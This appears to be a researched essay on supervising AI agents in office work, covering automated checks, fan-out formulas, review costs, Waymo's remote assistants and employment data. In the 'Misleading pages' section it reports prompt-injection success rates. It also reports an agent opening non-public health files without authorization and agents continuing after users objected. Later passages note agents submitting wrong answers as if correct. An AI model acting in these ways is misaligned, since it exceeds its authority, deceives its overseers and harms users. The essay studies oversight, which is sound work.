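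Automatic checks can therefore do much of the routine checking of short tasks with visible results, especially where a script can test an exact condition, such as whether the total matches the receipts. They can't yet replace a person for long tasks, hidden side effects or questions of judgment. They may also make supervisors less careful, because someone who sees "Checked" beside a report may decide not to read it. In the programming study, the hidden defects were in code that had passed its tests.

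### Misleading pages and exceeded authority

Some errors begin when the agent reads misleading text planted on a page. In its documentation for computer-use agents, Microsoft warns customers of this risk and advises them to run the agents only in trusted, isolated environments.

Developers test how often such text succeeds. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of 23.6% for Claude in the Chrome browser without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser and said this was still a meaningful risk. These figures predate the 2026 models and come from tests Anthropic selected, so they don't predict how often an ordinary user will have trouble. Even at 1%, an agent that encountered 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of following at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

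Supervisors are a weak defence against planted text for the same reason they miss dark patterns. Their attention follows what the agent is doing, and after planted text changes the agent's goal, each step may still look like a reasonable continuation of the one before.

Agents' unauthorized actions have also gone unnoticed for a long time. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Reading a file can't be undone, and it is harder to notice than a wrong payment because the finished work may look no different.

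Even when supervisors notice a problem, they can't always stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 60 cases out of 695 in which people had no chance to intervene in time, because the agent acted too fast or did not pause for approval. In another 42, an intervention or a handover to a person failed. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. These are reported incidents, so they don't show how common such failures are in normal use.

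### Designing around the limits

The usual reply is that employers shouldn't rely on constant attention. They can ask supervisors for judgment less often and at better moments, give them time to correct mistakes, and block the agent from taking the most harmful actions. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

Some direct evidence supports using fewer, better-chosen prompts. In the study of dark patterns, participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. But the sessions lasted about an hour, and Claude Code users, who see such prompts every day, approve nearly all of them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised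 it through a plan, but these supervisors were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. People therefore seem to prevent more errors by settling the plan than by watching the agent carry it out.

For an expense report, this favours one careful question at the start over thirty prompts along the way. The agent could list its assumptions, such as that the dinner was with a client and the minibar charge was personal. All the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) saw a need to constrain agents before giving them work, though they differed in how much they did so. But a list made at the start can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the agent still has to stop when a receipt is missing.

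Reversible actions give the supervisor more time to catch mistakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin to permanent changes wherever possible. This proposal is sensible but untested, and it works only if someone finds the error while it can still be reversed. A two-day delay before payment doesn't help with a wrong account code that someone notices three months later. Restoring the earlier state can also be difficult. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls repairing the damage after prevention has failed a neglected challenge.

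In a spot check, the supervisor looks carefully at a few cases instead of quickly at all of them. If 2% of reports contain unrelated errors, checking ten at random has only an 18% chance of finding one (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). If the agent has misunderstood an account code and entered it wrongly in 30% of reports, the same ten checks have a 97% chance of finding an example (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Spot checks are much better at finding the shared mistakes that make agents dangerous in large numbers than at finding isolated ones. They also give the supervisor regular feedback on how reliable the agent is. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

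An employer could also plant known errors to keep supervisors alert. Bainbridge thought that deliberately making a machine fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling the screeners afterwards that the pictures were a test. An expense system could do the same with an invented receipt, as long as it removed the receipt before anyone paid the claim.

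Bainbridge suggested that operators keep the skills they need to take over by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Similarly, an employee supervising an agent could file one report in ten herself. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. An employer that uses an agent to save on training may end up with nobody who can correct the agent.

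Of these measures, only restricted permissions work when nobody is paying attention. If the agent's account can save an expense report but not submit it, the agent can't submit it even when misled. Permissions can block access to other people's files in the same way. The restrictions must also leave the agent able to do its job, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measures both the share of unauthorized actions that a set of rules blocks and the share of necessary actions it allows. It also measures how long users take to write the rules.

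Permissions can't catch errors in work the agent is allowed to do. An agent with permission to enter expenses can still enter €32.40 instead of €23.40. To catch errors like that, the department still needs a script that compares the form with the receipt, or a person who reads both.

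## How many agents can one person supervise, and when does it pay?

If a department still needs a person to compare forms with receipts, it has to know how many agents that person can supervise. If the answer is one, the department has only moved its staff from doing the work to watching agents do it. Researchers studied the same problem with robots in the early 2000s. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can keep working at once.

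### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to get it working properly again. In their example, a simple robot heads across a field, stops when it meets a tree and waits for a new direction. Each robot takes up this share of her time:

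IT / (NT + IT)

The fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into all the time she has:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an agent works through a batch of expense claims for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of its supervisor's attention. During those 20 minutes, the supervisor can attend to 20/4 = 5 other agents like it, so one person can run 6 agents in total.

This schedule has no slack. Two agents may need her at once, or she may not notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time a machine spends waiting for attention (WT):

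FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent also waits 4 minutes, the fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and didn't realize a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where operators handled only exceptions, the reduction was 36%.

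The correction is probably too severe for much office work. It treats an agent's waiting time as if it used up the supervisor's attention, which is reasonable when she hasn't noticed that the agent has stopped. But if the agent is waiting because she is busy with another one, she is still getting work done, and the delay does no harm to something like a draft expense claim.

The supervisor's workload also limits how many agents she can handle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, six agents would keep the supervisor busy all the time, five for 83% of it and four for 67%, so four is more realistic than six. To supervise the five AIs that Karpathy imagined and stay below 70%, she would need agents that run for about 25 minutes between interventions.

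Neglect time is also harder to measure in an office, because an agent that misreads an account code keeps going, whereas the robot stops at the tree. If the agent goes wrong after five minutes and its supervisor checks it after twenty, its real neglect time is five minutes, and the fan-out is 5/4 + 1 = 2.25.

Fan-out can also rise without any benefit. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the agent took 40 minutes over each batch instead of 20, the fan-out would be 11, but the supervisor would still handle at most one batch every four minutes. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interactions take longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. Much of the interaction time is spent thinking, which nobody can time directly, so in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure the other quantities and calculate interaction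 time from them. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues propose a model that they report is more accurate than the earlier ones.

### Waymo's remote assistants

The robotaxi company Waymo has a much higher ratio of machines to people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 vehicles. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used less than two minutes of an assistant's paid time on average.

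The number of cars driving per assistant must be lower. The fleet covered just over four million miles a week, which averages about 8 miles per vehicle per hour around the clock, so many of the cars must have been parked, charging or standing in traffic at any moment.

When a car's software can't determine with confidence what to do, for example at an unusual road closure, the car sends a request, and an assistant replies with advice that the software can accept or reject. The assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so one person can help many cars. If each car needed one minute of help after every 42 minutes of driving, the fan-out could be 43. Continuous monitoring takes up a person's attention for as long as the machine runs, so its fan-out is close to one.

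Nobody outside the industry can check how accurate this is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that figure, the ratio of staff to vehicles doesn't show how long the cars can drive without help, or whether the assistants are busy or mostly waiting.

An office agent could work the same way only if it was safe while waiting for help. Aurora requires that its driverless trucks still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway, if no assistant answers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Most office agents can easily meet this condition by saving a draft.

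The agent must also recognize when it needs help, which is much harder. On long office tasks, agents have often guessed at missing information instead of asking for it. A supervisor who only answered requests would never see those cases. The supervisor's advice can also be wrong. The Markey report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

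### The cost test

A high fan-out doesn't guarantee a saving, because the employer also pays for the agent, for the work people have to redo and for the mistakes nobody catches. Supervised work is cheaper than having a person do the task when

c + wr + (1 − p)[d·wh + (1 − d)L] < wh

Here c is the cost of the agent's attempt, w is the reviewer's hourly wage, r is the time she spends reviewing and h is the time she would need to do the task herself. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the reviewer catches the failure with probability d and does the task herself, at a cost of wh. If she misses it, the employer loses L.

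Suppose the task takes a person 1.6 hours, the median for the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and she costs $30 an hour, so doing it herself costs $48. The agent costs $14 per attempt, close to what Simular reports for its own agent, and a 15-minute review costs $7.50.

| Agent's success rate | Failures caught | Loss from a missed failure | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | All | None missed | $48.40 |
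| 70% | All | None missed | $35.90 |
| 70% | 80% | $200 | $45.00 |
| 70% | 50% | $200 | $58.70 |
| 95% | 80% | $200 | $25.40 |
| 95% | No review | $200 | $24.00 |

If the agent fully completes 44% of tasks, roughly the best rate on OSWorld 2.0, it saves nothing even if the reviewer catches every failure. If labour cost $40 an hour, the agent would reduce the expected cost slightly, from $64 to about $60. More expensive labour makes the agent more attractive but also raises the cost of review.

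At 70%, the arrangement breaks even only if the reviewer catches about 73% of the failures. In recent experiments, people caught about half of the less obvious ones. At that catch rate, the supervised agent costs $58.70, over $10 more than a person working alone.

Costs also rise if the reviewer rejects correct work. If she redoes one in ten of the agent's correct results, this adds about $3.40 per task when the agent succeeds 70% of the time, which would cancel the $3 saving in the third row. On the other hand, the test favours people who do the task themselves by assuming they never make mistakes. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, although a reviewer can sometimes repair one in a few minutes.

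In the same example, the agent succeeds at 70% of tasks and the supervisor catches 80% of its failures, so she redoes 24% of the tasks. For each task the agent attempts, she spends 15 minutes on review and an average of 23 minutes redoing work. She therefore gets through about 2.5 times as many tasks as she would alone, however many agents are running. She still spends most of her day doing tasks herself, and these are probably the harder ones.

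### The test applied to professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation using real work collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including finance, law and nursing. Other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the published set, an expert took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86.

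GPT-5 was about 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody checked its work. But its work beat the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert tried the model once, reviewed the result and did the task herself whenever it wasn't good enough, the average cost was

$0.76 + $86 + (1 − 0.39) × $361 ≈ $307

This is only 1.18 times cheaper than working without the model. The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the comparisons, made the work more expensive. Review and rework remove almost all of the 474-fold difference, which is similar in size to Karpathy's thousandfold advantage for bits over atoms.

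Retrying until the model succeeds looks better, at 1.63 times cheaper. But this calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think it understates the savings, because people would improve their instructions and get faster at reviewing. It could also overstate them, since some tasks may be beyond the model however often the expert tries.

A better model would save more money, but the time spent on review limits the savings. If the model always succeeded and the expert still spent 109 minutes checking each result, the work would be about 4.2 times cheaper than before. An employer could save more than that only by shortening the review or skipping it for some tasks.

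Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all tasks. If reviewers missed half of these mistakes, an average cost of about $6,000 per missed mistake would cancel out the $54 saved per task. A wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, two of the paper's examples, could easily cost more.

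However, when GPT-5 lost these comparisons, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. The models are also from 2025, and current ones would do better. But the tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context, which employees often have to work out for themselves.

### When output outgrows review

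*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company where agents' output grew faster than people could check it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

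The company reached its goal after ten months. The monthly average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. He et al. attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased pull requests per developer by about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

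The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

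The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold. In practice, reviewers who reached the fan-out limit ran out of time and gave each change less attention rather than stopping the agents.

It isn't clear that the missing review hurt the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and in the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out a slower one. The missing review might have added little, or the harm from skipping it might appear later.

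Other projects show similar patterns. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects at 224 organizations, many of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both groups of pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

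A finance department would find it harder to supervise agents than these programmers do, because it would have no automatic tests for many of its judgments and no equivalent of a pull request to record who had checked what.

### Call centres

The two figures in Karpathy's forecast for call centres, AIs handling 80% of the volume and one supervisor for every five AIs, are hard to combine. Suppose all calls take the same time and the five AIs are always busy. For every 80 calls they handle, 20 go to their supervisor. In the time each AI takes to handle 16 calls, she would have to handle 20, so the calls alone would take up 125% of her time. The AIs would have to handle about 91% of the calls to leave her half her time for supervision, or other staff would have to take some of the calls that the AIs pass on. Karpathy's forecast was only a sketch, but the calculation shows how quickly the remaining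 calls fill a supervisor's day.

Klarna came fairly close to the 80%. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began to recruit people again, though it kept the assistant.

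In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. The employees' union replied that call volumes were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew all the cuts and apologized.

Both cases fit Karpathy's expectation that some companies would rehire, and Patel told him in October 2025 that there was already evidence of this at companies adopting AI. Two cases don't show how common rehiring is, since successful replacements may get less news coverage than reversals. Neither company announced how many AIs one person supervised, so their announcements don't test the other half of Karpathy's forecast.

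### If checking becomes the scarce part

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by the economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors, argues that the cost of checking work will limit how far companies can use agents safely. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make tasks cheaper to automate. But checking becomes more expensive when results take longer to appear, as when nobody questions an account code until the end of the quarter, and when few experts can judge them.

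They don't expect companies to slow down and wait for the reviewers. They expect many to use the work unchecked, so that hidden risks build up. The cost test shows why this can be tempting. Review saves money only if

wr < (1 − p) · d · (L − wh)

In the earlier example, a review costs $7.50 and catches 80% of failures, and each missed failure costs $200. At those prices, review stops paying for itself once the agent succeeds about 94% of the time, which is why the unchecked agent in the last row of the table is slightly cheaper than the checked one. If a missed failure cost $2,000, review would be worthwhile until the agent succeeded more than 99.5% of the time.

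So skipping review can be sensible for small, reversible mistakes, but it is dangerous if the employer doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time and each failure costs $200, of which customers bear $150. Without review, the employer pays $14 for the agent and an average of $15 for its failures. The total of $29 is less than the $48 for a person, but customers lose another $45 on average, which brings the full cost to $74.

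The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs study a different question, which is who does what when AI joins an organization. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), they use a model in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to specialists. In models of this kind, the number of workers one specialist can support is

n = 1 / [k(1 − z)]

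where z is the share of problems the workers solve themselves and k is the time it takes to help with one, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on it. If the workers solve 80% and help takes half as long as an attempt, a specialist can support ten. If they solve 44%, she can support fewer than four.

Ide and Talamàs conclude that AI able to work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable. The second conclusion fits research on customer service, where less experienced staff gained most from an AI assistant. Fairly basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and moves people towards hard problems. More advanced AI can take over the hard problems too and move people back towards routine work. The supervisor's job may therefore last only until the technology develops further.

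But workers in this kind of model know when they can't solve a problem and ask for help. Agents often submit wrong answers as if they were right, so the specialist must also look for errors in the cases they haven't passed to her. This extra work would reduce the number of agents she can support.

The same figures can illustrate Patel's suggestion that a person's wage rises until a machine can do the last 1% of her job, and then collapses. In the $48 task, the last 1% would take her about a minute. If an agent did the rest for $14, an employer could pay her up to $34 for that minute, or more than $2,000 an hour, without spending more than before.

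She would get that much only if few others could do the work. Patel himself adds this condition, contrasting a radiologist, who trains for years, with the person in the front seat of a robotaxi, who may be easy to replace. If a hundred clerks used to do the whole job and all of them can do the last 1%, they will compete for about one position's worth of work unless demand grows enormously, and their wages are more likely to fall. The people who gain would be those whose judgment employers can't easily find elsewhere, the same group Catalini and his co-authors expect to be scarce.

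### What employment data can show

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses ADP payroll records to track employment at 25,000 American firms up to April 2026. It ranks more than 730 occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment has grown a little more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations (1.1% a year) than in the least exposed fifth (2.0%).

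The difference is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment has declined substantially among young software developers and customer service workers. Employment has also done worse in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but it shows no clear relationship with how often people use AI as a collaborator.

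We might expect this if agents were taking over junior work while firms kept experienced people to check it. If so, this shift could also speed up the loss of skills Bainbridge warned about. But other explanations are possible. The Stanford researchers cite a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no connection with whether a firm encouraged AI use. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and a third found that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Several studies of the whole American labour market find no overall effect.

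The sample also leaves out new companies, which may be the most likely to organize their work around agents, because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP for the full five years. An occupation's exposure is an estimate of what AI could affect, not of what a particular firm has automated. A fall in the number of young customer service workers could therefore result from AIs taking 80% of calls or from a firm moving its call centre abroad.

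Payroll records don't show how many agents a person supervises, how long she spends on each case or how many errors she misses. To test Patel's suggestion, researchers would need wage data that separates people who do the last human part of a job from everyone else with the same job title. To test the cost argument, they would need employers' records of review time, rework and losses, which few firms have reason to publish.
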